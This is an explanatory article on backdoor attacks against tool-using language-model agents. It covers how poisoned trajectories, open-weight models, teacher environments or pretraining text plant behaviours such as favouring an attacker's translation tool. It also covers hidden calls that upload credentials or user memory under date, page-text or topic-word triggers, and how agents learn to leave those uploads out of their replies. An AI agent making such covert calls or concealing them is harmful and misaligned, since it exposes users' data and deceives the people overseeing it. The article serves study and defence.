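# Backdoors that corrupt an AI agent's intermediate actions while the final result looks correct

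## How tool-using agents work and how a backdoor enters them

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls tools such as a search engine, a translation service or a computer's command line, reads what they return, and continues until the task is finished. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through its training and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers and later in text models, where the planted behaviour was a wrong label or a harmful reply that anyone who looked at the output could in principle notice. An agent takes many steps between the request and the answer, so an attacker can plant the behaviour in those steps and leave the answer correct. For example, the agent might translate a paragraph correctly but always use the translation service the attacker prefers, or it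 might make an extra tool call that sends the user's data elsewhere.

### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to translate a paragraph from Portuguese into English. The model first writes a *thought*, a line or two of reasoning that the job needs a translation tool. It then writes an *action*, a call to such a tool with the paragraph as its input. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a named function with a fixed input format, and a tool call as structured text that fits that format. The model only writes the call. A surrounding program, the harness, runs it, often with the user's privileges on the machine, and adds the result, called the *observation*, to the text that the model reads next.

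If the tool returns good English but leaves one legal term in Portuguese, the model repeats the cycle. It writes a thought (the term needs looking up) and an action (a call to a dictionary), then receives an observation (the dictionary entry). On the third pass, it writes a last thought and then the finished translation instead of another call.

This way of interleaving reasoning with action goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which got it out of ordinary language models mostly by prompting, with a few examples in which people had typed their thoughts above their actions. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, took it as the template for their analysis of agent backdoors, and their notation is handy. Write q for the request, ta_i for the thought and action of step i taken together (the action usually follows directly from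 the thought), and o_i for the observation that comes back. The translation job is then the trajectory

(q, ta_1, o_1, ta_2, o_2, ta_3)

and a job of N steps runs from ta_1 to ta_N with N−1 observations in between. The last step, ta_N, holds the final answer. Two lines describe how such a record comes about:

ta_i ~ π_θ(ta_i | q, ta_1, o_1, …, ta_i−1, o_i−1)

o_i = O(ta_i)

In the first line, π_θ is the model with weights θ. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next thought and action, and the agent samples one of them to produce each ta. In the second line, O is the environment, which is whatever responds to the call and produces each o. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so changing an early action can change the input to every later step.

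The user may look at very little of this. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible progression in which people who run an agent on their own machine review each tool call at first, switch to automatic approval as the results keep coming out right, and then read only the agent's summary, so they see only q and ta_N.

### How an agent learns from examples

Prompting alone can get a model through the loop, but developers who want a reliable agent usually train it further. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories. People can write these by hand, or, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes, a stronger model can generate them. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a typical case in *Malice in Agentland*. To train a customer-service agent for an online shop, they had a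 large "teacher" model attempt 500 practice tasks ten times each, with a second model playing the customer. They kept the successful attempts, which left 4,000 examples for smaller "student" models to copy.

During SFT the model reads an example trajectory and, at each point, assigns a probability to what comes next. Training adjusts the weights so that the text in the example becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

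loss = − Σ log π_θ(ta_i | q, ta_1, o_1, …, ta_i−1, o_i−1), summed over i = 1 to N.

The sum includes only the agent's own turns. The request and the observations are *masked*, meaning they serve as context but add no terms to the sum. This seems natural, since a deployed agent never has to write an observation.

Masking is a convention and may not be the best one. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without masking on the same trajectories. After SFT, the two versions solved about the same share of command-line tasks on a single try (4.5% with masking, 4.4% without). After a further round of reinforcement learning, the unmasked version solved 7.2% and the masked version 5.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the masked version stayed ahead on single tries but fell behind with sixteen tries per task. Action-only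 training is still the standard, and most work on agent backdoors assumes it.

This loss has a term for every step, and all the terms have the same form. Copying ta_1 lowers the loss in the same way as copying ta_N, whether or not the step helped with the task. An attacker who poisons a trajectory therefore has N steps to rewrite, compared with the single reply in a chatbot's training example. Masking does not keep a trigger out. Syros and colleagues point out that masked text still conditions the model, so an example can teach the model to take a certain kind of action after a certain kind of observation without training it to produce the observation.

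An agent trained by imitation makes small departures from its teacher when it works on its own, and these soon add up to a history unlike anything in the examples. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives this as the reason for following SFT with reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts tasks itself and a reward scores the attempts. Many agent developers use GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If four attempts at one translation job earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the agent's actions in the two above-average attempts more probable and its actions in the other two less probable. Developers also mask the observations here. In the version of GRPO that *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, training multiplies the combined log-probability of all the actions in an attempt by a single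 number. Very often the reward is a pass or fail on the finished task.

Imitation is still useful for training agents. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. SFT was consistently stronger on tasks like those in training, and GRPO had only a modest advantage on other datasets. Example trajectories therefore remain a main part of agent training, and whoever writes them can influence how the agent behaves.

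### Triggers, ratios and rates

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Early work used odd strings that never occur in normal text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that a trigger is now better understood as a class of conditions, including long text templates, topics and cues that carry across languages. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is the year in the system date. In one of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, it is any request for a translation. An attacker has to find a way to deliver a secret string, but when the trigger is an ordinary phrase, ordinary users unknowingly activate the backdoor themselves.

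In a made-up example, a developer fine-tunes an agent on 1,000 trajectories, and an attacker has planted behaviour in 50 of them, so the *poisoning ratio* is 5%. A tester who knows the trigger then runs the agent on 200 tasks that contain it and 200 that do not.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | planted behaviour in 180 of the 200 triggered tasks | 90% |
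| False-trigger rate | planted behaviour in 2 of the 200 tasks without the trigger | 1% |
| Task success rate, trigger present | correct completion of 150 of the 200 triggered tasks | 75% |
| Task success rate, no trigger | correct completion of 152 of the other 200 | 76% |

The first and third rows add up to more than 100% because the agent can complete the user's task and carry out the attacker's goal in the same run. Over the same 200 tasks, it did what the attacker wanted 180 times and what the user wanted 150 times, so it did both in at least 130 tasks. A backdoor that made the task fail could not produce that overlap. Some papers report a pass rate instead of the task success rate, but it measures nearly the same thing. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't compute the first row and has to rely on task success alone.

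An attack's poisoning ratio depends on which training examples are counted, and Yang and colleagues report two ratios for each model. In their shopping experiments, 50 poisoned examples make up 2.6% of the whole training set, which mixes six kinds of task, but 12.5% of the shopping examples. They also report how often the backdoor fired without its trigger, a request for sneakers. On 200 requests that did not contain that word, the backdoored agents still chose the attacker's brand in one or two cases, all of them requests for other shoes.

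### Where the poison gets in

Boisvert and colleagues describe several points at which an attacker can reach an agent's training, with different levels of access required.

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is through the fine-tuning data. Developers pull trajectories from public repositories and outside vendors, and an attacker can pose as one of these suppliers and contribute examples in which the agent takes the planted action after the trigger appears.

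An attacker can also publish a whole model. Many developers start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and choose among them largely by benchmark score. The publisher controls all of the model's training, and Syros and colleagues observe that nobody can read weights the way they read source code.

A backdoor can also enter through the environment in which a teacher model collects trajectories. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher will encounter can plant instructions there for the teacher to follow, without ever touching the dataset. The record of the teacher following them goes into the training set, and the student model learns from it as from any other example.

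The earliest place a backdoor can enter is the pretraining corpus, the web text from which a model first learns language. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the text. They then turned the models into command-line agents through SFT, tuning on human preferences, and GRPO, using only clean data. The backdoor survived this training, with an ASR of about 92% in the largest model and a false-trigger rate at or near zero.

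The 92% figure is generous. It covers only the more successful of two triggers, ordinary-looking file paths, and counts a prompt as a success if the planted command appeared in any of 32 attempts. By the same count, the other trigger, a rare string, reached 10.5%. Hu and colleagues defend this rule because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but the rule makes the figure hard to compare with an ASR that counts single attempts. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can enter an agent this way. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent still completes the user's task correctly once the trigger appears, because Hu and colleagues measured competence on clean prompts.

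### What changes, and where the trigger lies

A backdoor can act on different parts of an agent's trajectory. Yang and colleagues classify backdoors first by whether they change the final answer, then divide those that do by where the trigger appears. In the table, a prime (′) marks what the attacker altered in a training example, and j is the first altered step. The table omits observations because the environment supplies them and the attacker does not write them directly.

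| Form | Where the trigger lies | What changes | Poisoned example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | in the user's request | steps from j on, and the final answer | (q′, ta_1, …, ta_j′, …, ta_N′) |
| Observation-Attack | in something a tool returns | steps after that observation, and the final answer | (q, ta_1, …, ta_j′, …, ta_N′) |
| Thought-Attack | in the experiment, the kind of task | the steps before the answer | (q, ta_1′, …, ta_N−1′, ta_N) |

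Their shopping agent shows the difference between the first two rows. Under Query-Attack, a request for sneakers makes the agent search only for one brand from its first action. Under Observation-Attack, the agent searches the whole shop as it should, but if that brand appears in the results, it buys it without checking whether another product would suit the user better. Both attacks change which shoes the user gets, so the corruption reaches the final result, where a careful buyer might catch it.

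Thought-Attack leaves ta_N unchanged. Yang and colleagues' example is an agent with several translation tools that always calls the one the attacker picked, while the user still gets a correct translation. The name is a little misleading, since a thought by itself has no effect outside the model. Any harm comes through the agent's actions, which determine which company receives the text, what else is sent, and to whom. A single altered intermediate step is enough for the form to apply, although the formula implies that all of them change. Yang and colleagues say they wrote it that way for convenience.

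The scheme also has a gap, which later attacks have filled. It distinguishes backdoors by the trigger's location only when they change the final answer, but a trigger in an observation can also activate a backdoor that leaves the answer unchanged. *Kerkoporta* describes such a backdoor. The trigger arrives in a tool's result, the agent makes the attacker's call as well as the one the task needs, and its final reply mentions only the task. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is the date, which is part of the standing text that the harness supplies before the user types anything, so it is in neither the request nor an observation. These attacks add a *hidden call*, a tool call beyond those the task needs, whereas the translation example swaps one suitable tool for another.

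## Choosing the attacker's tool and still giving the right answer

The simplest way to corrupt an agent's intermediate actions without changing its result is to swap one working tool for another, as the backdoored translation agent does. Yang and colleagues defined a training objective for this form of attack, called Thought-Attack, and tested it on an agent with three translation tools. The objective is clear and still useful, but the experiment shows less than it seems to, mainly because of the agent they used for comparison.

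### What the training rewards

Let H_i stand for everything in a training example that comes before step i: the request, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the observations. H_1 is just the request. Thought-Attack training looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[ π_θ(ta_1′ | H_1) × … × π_θ(ta_N−1′ | H_N−1) × π_θ(ta_N | H_N) ]

E is the average over the poisoned examples. A prime again marks what the attacker altered, so every factor except the last is the probability that the model takes one of the attacker's steps. The last factor is the probability that it then gives the correct answer.

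Because the factors multiply, the model scores well only if it both follows the attacker's path and gives the correct answer. Suppose a job has two altered steps and an answer, and the model gives each altered step a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer 0.8. The product is about 0.65. If the probability of the correct answer is only 0.1, the product falls to about 0.08. An agent that translates perfectly but avoids the attacker's tool also scores badly.

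In the last factor, the answer ta_N is unaltered, but the history H_N before it contains the attacker's steps. Each poisoned example therefore trains the model to give the right answer after taking those steps, using whatever the attacker's tool returned.

The negative logarithm of the product is a sum, and this sum is the ordinary SFT loss from the previous section. Averaging logarithms differs slightly from averaging products, but both averages are higher for a model that gives every step in the examples a high probability. The attacker therefore needs no special training method. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker only has to create the poisoned examples and fine-tune the model on a mixture of those and clean ones.

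Compare the objective for Query-Attack, where the trigger is in the request and the alteration runs from step j to the end:

E[ π_θ(ta_1 | H_1) × … × π_θ(ta_j′ | H_j) × … × π_θ(ta_N′ | H_N) ]

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent asked to delete one file. The agent moves to the right directory and lists its contents, but then deletes every file there. Anyone who looks in the directory afterwards will see the damage. The last factor rewards this corrupted ending, ta_N′, whereas in Thought-Attack it rewards the ending the user asked for. Both attacks otherwise use the same training procedure, on different data.

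*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Its poisoned examples are much like those of Thought-Attack, with the original question, altered reasoning and the correct answer, but the attacker wants to change the model's answers on a different task. Checking that every answer in a dataset is right therefore doesn't show that a model trained on it will answer correctly.

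### Why the observations change too

An altered tool call generally gets a different response from the environment, even though the attacker does not write the observations. Yang and colleagues mark the later observations as changed in their formulas and explain in a footnote that the backdoor may cause these changes, but the attacker does not introduce them directly.

The shopping example in Yang and colleagues' conference slides shows this. A user wants black sneakers in size 10 for under $170. An ordinary agent searches Amazon and buys a pair of Pumas. The Thought-Attack agent searches eBay, which the attacker chose, and also buys the Pumas. The two searches return different lists, with an Adidas shoe next to the Puma in one and a Nike in the other, but the Puma is the best buy in both.

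That limits what "unchanged" can mean. Two translation services rarely translate a long paragraph identically, so an agent that passes on the target tool's output will usually give a different text from one that used a rival tool, though both can be correct. In the formula, ta_N is literally the unaltered answer, but in the experiment Yang and colleagues measured whether the agent completed the task. The looser meaning, task completion, is the one that matters to users and to an attacker, who only needs users not to complain.

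The paper is inconsistent about whether Thought-Attack changes the observations. Its discussion of defences describes the attack as especially hard to catch because it changes neither the observations nor the outputs. Its footnote is more accurate, since the observations stay the same only when the two tools return the same thing. Otherwise, a record of the run contains both a different call and a different response. The attack also depends on the quality of the favoured tool. If the attacker's translation service were bad, the agent would have to repair the translation itself or fail to give the good answer that the objective requires.

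### The translation experiment

For the test, Yang and colleagues used ToolBench, a collection of about 126,000 trajectories in which a model solves requests by calling real web services. They didn't have the resources to train on all of them, so they kept about 4,000 from five categories: films, maps, translation, transport and education. They trained LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

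Three tools in this subset can do most translation jobs: "Bidirectional Text Language Translation", "Translate All Languages" and "Translate_v3". Yang and colleagues made Translate_v3 the target. They fixed the number of translation examples at 80 and varied how many called Translate_v3, splitting the rest evenly between the other two tools.

| Target's share of translation examples | Examples calling Translate_v3 | Examples calling each rival | Target examples as a share of all training data |
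|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("clean") | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | about 0.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | about 1% |
| 75% | 60 | 10 | about 1.5% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | about 2% |

At 75%, for instance, the training data contains 60 translation jobs done with Translate_v3, 10 with each rival, and close to 4,000 trajectories about other things. Even at 100%, the poisoned examples are a small part of the data. Yang and colleagues note that 100% is realistic for this kind of attack. The attacker wants the tool called on every relevant request, so they have no reason to leave in examples that call anything else.

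Yang and colleagues selected existing trajectories from ToolBench to get the proportions they wanted, so each poisoned example is a genuine record of a tool doing its job, and the attack lies entirely in the proportions. They suggest that users check the quality and toxicity of trajectories before training on them. That is sensible in general, but someone who read these 80 examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

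Yang and colleagues tested each trained agent on 100 translation requests and 100 requests from the other categories. They measured the pass rate on both sets and the attack success rate on the translation requests. Their charts show that the poisoned agents had pass rates similar to the clean agent's but were more likely to call Translate_v3 for translations. They conclude that an attacker can control only an agent's intermediate steps and leave its outputs correct.

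"Similar" is a fairly loose finding at this sample size. If two agents each complete half of all such requests in the long run, their scores on separate sets of 100 will differ by ten points or more about one time in six, so a modest loss of competence could go unnoticed. The test also covered only one model, one target tool and one kind of task, the last of which Yang and colleagues list among their limitations.

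### Only the attacker's tool, or the tool at least once

An agent may call more than one tool on a translation job, so there are two ways to count a success. *ASR-only* is the share of translation runs in which the agent uses Translate_v3 and no other tool for the translation. *ASR-once* is the share in which it calls Translate_v3 at least once, so it is never lower than ASR-only. If the agent uses only Translate_v3 in 60 of 100 runs, uses it together with another translation tool in 15, and never uses it in the other 25, ASR-only is 60% and ASR-once is 75%.

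The measures correspond to different harms. Yang and colleagues connect ASR-once with eavesdropping. If the owner of a translation service wants to read a confidential letter, one call containing the letter is enough, even if the agent also uses a competitor. They connect ASR-only with cases where the agent isn't supposed to call the tool, which is slightly odd, since a single call would already break that rule. ASR-only better fits a vendor who wants all the business, such as the fee for every call or the usage figures that come from having no competition.

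Both counts can mislead when tools fail. If the agent calls Translate_v3 first, gets an error, and finishes with a rival tool, ASR-only records a failure even though the agent preferred the target. If the agent starts with a rival, gets an error, and falls back on Translate_v3, ASR-once records a success even though the agent showed no preference for the target. Recording which tool the agent calls first would avoid both problems.

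How often an agent calls a tool also depends on which tools it can see. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this problem in Agent Security Bench, a set of tests in which an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. The benchmark included that tool among the options for each subtask even when the agent had not selected it. When the agent could choose freely from the full set of tools, including the attacker's, the success rate fell from 70% to 9.25%. Those attacks use planted instructions rather than poisoned training, but the same caution applies to the translation experiment, where Yang and colleagues trained a separate retrieval model to find tools for the agent. If that model offers only one translation tool for a request, a call to that tool doesn't show that the agent prefers it.

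### How much of it is ordinary imitation

The agent that Yang and colleagues label clean never saw Translate_v3 in training, because all 80 of its translation examples used the two rival tools. It is a poor stand-in for an agent that nobody has tampered with, since an innocent developer who drew translation examples from ToolBench would have included some calls to all three tools. Part of the rise from 0% to any higher share may therefore come from the backdoored agent learning that Translate_v3 exists and how to call it.

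The 25% condition is stranger because the attacker's tool, Translate_v3, appears in only 20 training examples, while each of its two rivals appears in 30. The attack success rate still goes up if the agent calls Translate_v3 more often than the clean agent does.

An agent that picked tools in proportion to how often it had seen them in training would call the target in 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of runs, matching its four shares of the training data. An agent that always picked the most common tool would never call the target at 25% and would always call it from 50% upwards. Real agents fall between the two, and they also respond to the request and to each tool's name and description. SFT should therefore produce a steep rise in attack success on any dataset with these proportions, regardless of who built it or why.

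The attack still works if the model is only copying tool frequencies, and a vendor who gets 75% of the translation jobs benefits whatever the mechanism. But the attack's effect is the number of calls the vendor gets beyond what it would have gotten from clean data, and that can't be measured against a baseline with no target calls. A better baseline would train on the three tools in equal numbers (27, 27 and 26 of the 80 examples) or in ToolBench's natural proportions.

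The target tool should also be rotated by training three agents, each with a different tool at 75%, to see whether each one favours its own. If all three lean towards Translate_v3, something about that tool is partly causing the preference. The name alone could matter. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) replaced the attacker's tool names in Agent Security Bench, which hinted at a threat, with neutral ones. The attack success rate rose from 36.67% to 48.34% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% for Haiku 4.5. Slightly changing the formatting of the names had no clear effect, so the agents were apparently responding to what the names meant.

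Rotation has another benefit, because selecting trajectories by tool also changes which requests the agent sees in training. The 4,000 trajectories come from a part of ToolBench in which each request concerns the functions of a single tool. The agent trained on 80 Translate_v3 examples therefore saw a different set of requests from the clean agent, which could account for some of the difference in behaviour.

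None of these controls would show that the agent had learned a *condition*, which is what people usually mean by a backdoor. To show that, an experimenter needs two datasets with the same number of target calls, say 40 out of 80. In the first, the 40 calls are scattered at random over the translation requests. In the second, they all fall on one kind of text, such as contracts. The first dataset should produce an agent that only copies the frequency, using the target about equally often for contracts and for everything else. If the second produces an agent that uses the target for contracts and seldom otherwise, frequency can't explain the difference, because both datasets contain the same number of target calls.

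### Whether a kind of task can be a trigger

In the translation experiment, every translation request counts as triggered. Usually, a backdoor has a secret trigger held by the attacker, and the agent behaves well until the attacker uses it. For example, *BadAgent*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues, describes an attacker who activates the backdoor by showing the agent a trigger in its input or environment, after which the agent carries out harmful operations.

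An agent that always translates with Translate_v3 has a default, as plenty of harmless software does, but no such secret. Every translation request triggers the behavior, so the only contrast is with other kinds of task. That contrast reveals little, because neither a poisoned agent nor a clean one has any reason to call a translation tool when looking up film times. Yang and colleagues measured only the pass rate on the 100 other requests. A false-trigger rate would have been near zero for both agents.

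The same training set could come about by accident. Someone who collects translation examples and has an account with only one service will produce a dataset like the one at 100%, and an agent trained on the same examples in the same way would behave identically. The difference is who chose the proportions and why, which nobody can read from the weights. Yang and colleagues come close to conceding this when they suggest a benign use for the technique, building personalised agents that reason and act as their users have asked.

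They argue that a traditional backdoor mainly hurts whoever deployed the model, because the attacker has to activate it. A backdoor that ordinary users unknowingly activate can harm society at large, and the attacker profits each time. This is a good reason not to consider the attack less serious because its trigger is broad. A vendor who has paid for a preference wants it to apply to as many requests as possible, so requiring a secret string would defeat the purpose.

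The scale of the harm is a weaker answer to the complaint about the word "backdoor", because large-scale harm doesn't make a default a backdoor. The translation agent barely fits the definition, and only because someone planted the preference on purpose. "Planted preference" would be a more exact name for what the experiment produced.

A backdoor with a secret trigger can survive testing because testers never happen to use the trigger. The translation backdoor is active in every translation test, but testers miss it because they look at the translation, which is correct. Searching for hidden trigger phrases would not help find it. Listing the tools the agent called over a few hundred translation jobs would reveal the pattern immediately, though not whether anyone had planted it.

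LLaMA2-7B is far weaker than the models people build agents on today, so the experiment's success rates are not good estimates for current agents. Yang and colleagues' framework remains more relevant. Li and colleagues treat it in their survey as the systematic formalisation of agent backdoors, and *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) keeps its main idea, that the malicious action can occur in any intermediate step, with a single keyword in the request or a particular file in a directory as the trigger. Later experiments use newer models and a wider range of tasks. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) covers question answering, coding, driving and web tasks, and measures attack success and task success on the same triggered runs.

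Later attacks also use triggers that are separate from the task, and these seem harder to install. In *SilentCall*, where the trigger is the date, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the poisoned and benign data across 161 training runs and found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Yang and colleagues never used more than 80. The models and planted behaviours differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with a general behaviour being easier to train than a conditional one. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that once the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, the behaviour spread to requests without the trigger. In the translation experiment, that spread would not have hurt the attacker, who aimed to capture every translation.

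## Adding a hidden call beside the correct one

An attacker who only wants the user's data can have the agent make the call the task needs and add a hidden call that sends the data out. The attacker doesn't have to do any of the user's work, whereas a vendor that wants agents to prefer its translation service has to run one that works.

### Why the answer need not change

Suppose a user asks why a web server won't start. An ordinary agent reads the server's log (ta_1), receives its contents (o_1), and reports that another program is already using the port (ta_2). A backdoored agent makes the same call and, alongside it, a hidden call, h, that uploads the passwords stored on the machine. A second result, o_h, confirms the upload.

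Ordinary agent: (q, ta_1, o_1, ta_2)

Backdoored agent: (q, ta_1 + h, o_1 + o_h, ta_2)

The log is in both trajectories, so the backdoored agent has the information it needs to give the same answer. When an agent swaps one tool for another, o_1 changes, and the answer depends on how good the attacker's tool is. The answer doesn't depend on the result of a hidden call, so that result can be useless to the user.

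Many harnesses allow several calls in one action. In those that don't, the hidden call h takes its own step, and the trajectory becomes (q, ta_1, o_1, h, o_h, ta_2). This trajectory is one step longer, but the agent still has the log when it writes its answer.

The answer could still change if the hidden call altered something the task depends on, such as the log file. It could also change because o_h is now in the model's context when it answers, and models tend to mention an upload that appears there. An attacker therefore has to train the agent both to make the call and to leave it out of the answer.

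### A date as the trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues started from about 9,500 conversations, written by language models, in which an assistant solves software problems by running shell commands. They made two copies of each, one with a date before 2026 and no other change, and one with a date in 2026 and an extra call that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 3,181 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. For comparison, they trained another version of each model on only the pre-2026 copies.

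They then gave each model 1,000 requests with an earlier date and 1,000 with a date in 2026.

| Model | Correct call, earlier date | Hidden call, earlier date | Hidden call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean copies only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, both copies | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 8B, clean copies only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, both copies | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Unlike the translation experiment, this one can show that the agent learned a condition. Changing only the year raises the share of requests in which the agent makes the hidden call from under 1% to over 99%. Half of the training examples contained the call, so a model that only copied how often it appeared would make it about equally often in every year.

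It is unclear whether the models learned to make the hidden call only in 2026 or in later years too. Pallakonda and colleagues describe an agent that behaves well until the date reaches the chosen year, but all their poisoned examples are dated 2026, and their tests compare 2026 with earlier years.

In 95 to 97% of the cases where the hidden call appeared, the agent also made the correct call. In the rest, it made only the hidden call and skipped the user's task, which Pallakonda and colleagues consider the attack's most visible failure. This rate is their only measure of how well the agent serves the user once the trigger is present, and it covers only the call, not whether the agent finished the task. They probably counted correct calls more loosely here than in the table, because otherwise the agents would have chosen the correct call more often in 2026 (about 96%) than in earlier years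 (about 88%).

### How the agent learns to leave the call out

None of the poisoned models mentioned the upload in any reply under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next word. With random sampling, they mentioned it in fewer than 0.4% of replies, even when the randomness was set very high. When Pallakonda and colleagues put the same call and its result into the original model's context, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the poisoned models had learned not to mention it.

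They learned it from the way Pallakonda and colleagues built the examples. A poisoned copy is the original conversation with the extra call and its result inserted, and everything after that point stays as it was. In the web server example, the last term of the training loss is

− log π_θ(ta_2 | q, ta_1 + h, o_1 + o_h)

Here ta_2 is the reply from the original conversation, which contained no upload. Lowering this term makes that reply more probable after a hidden call and replies that mention the call less probable, so the agent learns to reply as if the upload had never happened. The last factor of the Thought-Attack objective follows the same pattern, an unaltered answer after an altered history.

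Every reply in the poisoned data is a true account of the user's task. The call inserted above the reply makes it misleading, so the attacker doesn't have to write any deceptive sentences.

Training that rewards silence directly was unnecessary. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) had planted malicious behaviour in tool-using agents in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. For *SilentCall* they again tried a second stage, with a reward that favoured making the hidden call and not mentioning it. The agents already never mentioned the call before this stage, and it changed the attack success rate at greedy decoding by at most 0.2 percentage points.

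The count of zero could have missed vague remarks such as "I also backed up your settings", because the researchers searched each reply for a marker from the upload and checked only the flagged replies by hand. Such misses would hardly explain the gap between over 90% and zero, but strictly, the result is that no reply identified the upload. It also comes from one payload and one family of models.

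### Hidden calls in a shop and a browser

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues put the trigger in an observation and tested two kinds of agent. The first is the online shop's customer-service agent described earlier, which looks up and changes orders in a simulation called τ-Bench. When a customer's record contains a particular routine-looking privacy notice, the agent sends the customer's data to an outside server and then continues with the task. In one poisoned training example shown in the paper, the agent exchanges a customer's jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and reports a refund of $7.98, but doesn't tell her that it sent her data elsewhere. Boisvert and colleagues didn't count how often their trained agents mentioned the call, but training on examples like this should also teach agents not to mention it.

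The second agent browses copies of real websites in WebArena. Its trigger is text in the page's code that a person looking at the page can't see. When the agent reads this text, it sends the user's goal to a remote server. Here the hidden call takes a whole step, because the agent can only take one action at a time.

They tested three of the entry points described earlier: poisoned examples, a poisoned model that a developer trains further on clean data, and instructions planted in a teacher model's environment.

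| Entry point | ASR on τ-Bench | ASR on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 97.1% (100 examples) | 99.1% (454 examples) |
| Poisoned model, then clean training | above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% (200 examples) | 91.7% (1,242 examples) |

The middle row is less alarming than it looks because the published models started with very heavy poisoning, in half of the τ-Bench data and a quarter of the WebArena data. A backdoor planted with less poisoned data might not survive clean training as well.

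The bottom row needs a different correction because its trigger is the planted instruction itself, which an agent may obey without being trained to. Boisvert and colleagues found that, before the poisoned training, the agent obeyed in 17% of cases on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training therefore added about 83 percentage points on τ-Bench and 51 on WebArena. That effect is large, but the training worsened an existing weakness, whereas a harmless privacy notice has no effect on an untrained agent.

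It is unclear whether adding the hidden call makes an agent worse at the user's task. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that poisoned agents match clean ones on task success, but on τ-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with 200 poisoned examples completed 35.4% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for the clean one. Each figure has a margin of about 2.6 points, so the gap could be chance, but it is too wide to call a match. An agent trained with far more poisoned examples completed 39.1%, which suggests that any loss does not simply grow with the number of poisoned examples. Coding agents can lose some ability as well, and Syros and colleagues added a light round of reinforcement learning to recover it.

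A hidden call can carry over to a different job from the one the agent learned it on. Boisvert and colleagues tested the agents trained on the shop with airline bookings. The 7-billion-parameter agent made the hidden call in 82% of triggered tasks, although no airline example had contained it. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with the same poisoning ratio made it in 1%.

These attacks require the agent to have a tool that can send the data. The τ-Bench agent could send customer data to a web address, and Boisvert and colleagues added calls to outside services to the web agent's list of actions. They argue that deployed agents often have such tools, for logging or for linking to other systems, and that an attacker could otherwise use an approved tool such as email. That seems right for agents with a command line or open web access. A shop's agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds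 would have no tool this attack could use.

### Topic words as the trigger

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used triggers that users type themselves when asking for help, so the attacker doesn't need to get anything like the privacy notice or the hidden web text to the agent. Their attack, Back-Reveal, targets people who download a model specialised for their field. Zhang and Pei built versions for livestreamers, for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and for students of AI. The trigger is a set of one to five words from the field, and the agent makes the hidden call when a request contains all of them. A carer who asks about a common dementia drug could set it off without any further action by the attacker.

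The agent first reads its session memory, where many systems store the user's name, location, contact details and earlier conversations. An assistant has good reasons to read this memory. The agent then searches the web for the answer and, in the same list of calls, makes a second request that looks like a lookup in online documentation. That request sends the stored data to the attacker's server. In Zhang and Pei's side-by-side example, the poisoned trajectory has one more item in the list than the normal one.

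The agent also receives whatever the attacker's server returns as an observation, alongside the real search results. In *SilentCall* the hidden call returns only a confirmation, but in Back-Reveal it returns text chosen by the attacker, which the agent reads before answering. The answer can stay correct if that text is accurate and relevant, so the attacker can choose whether to leave it intact. The attacker can also use the text to steer the conversation towards details the user hasn't given yet.

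Zhang and Pei tested models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the agent read the memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server.

| Trigger length | ASR, range over models and fields | False-trigger rate, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Two words | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Five words | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

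Longer triggers did better on both counts. Each extra word makes the condition more specific and gives the model another cue that the condition holds.

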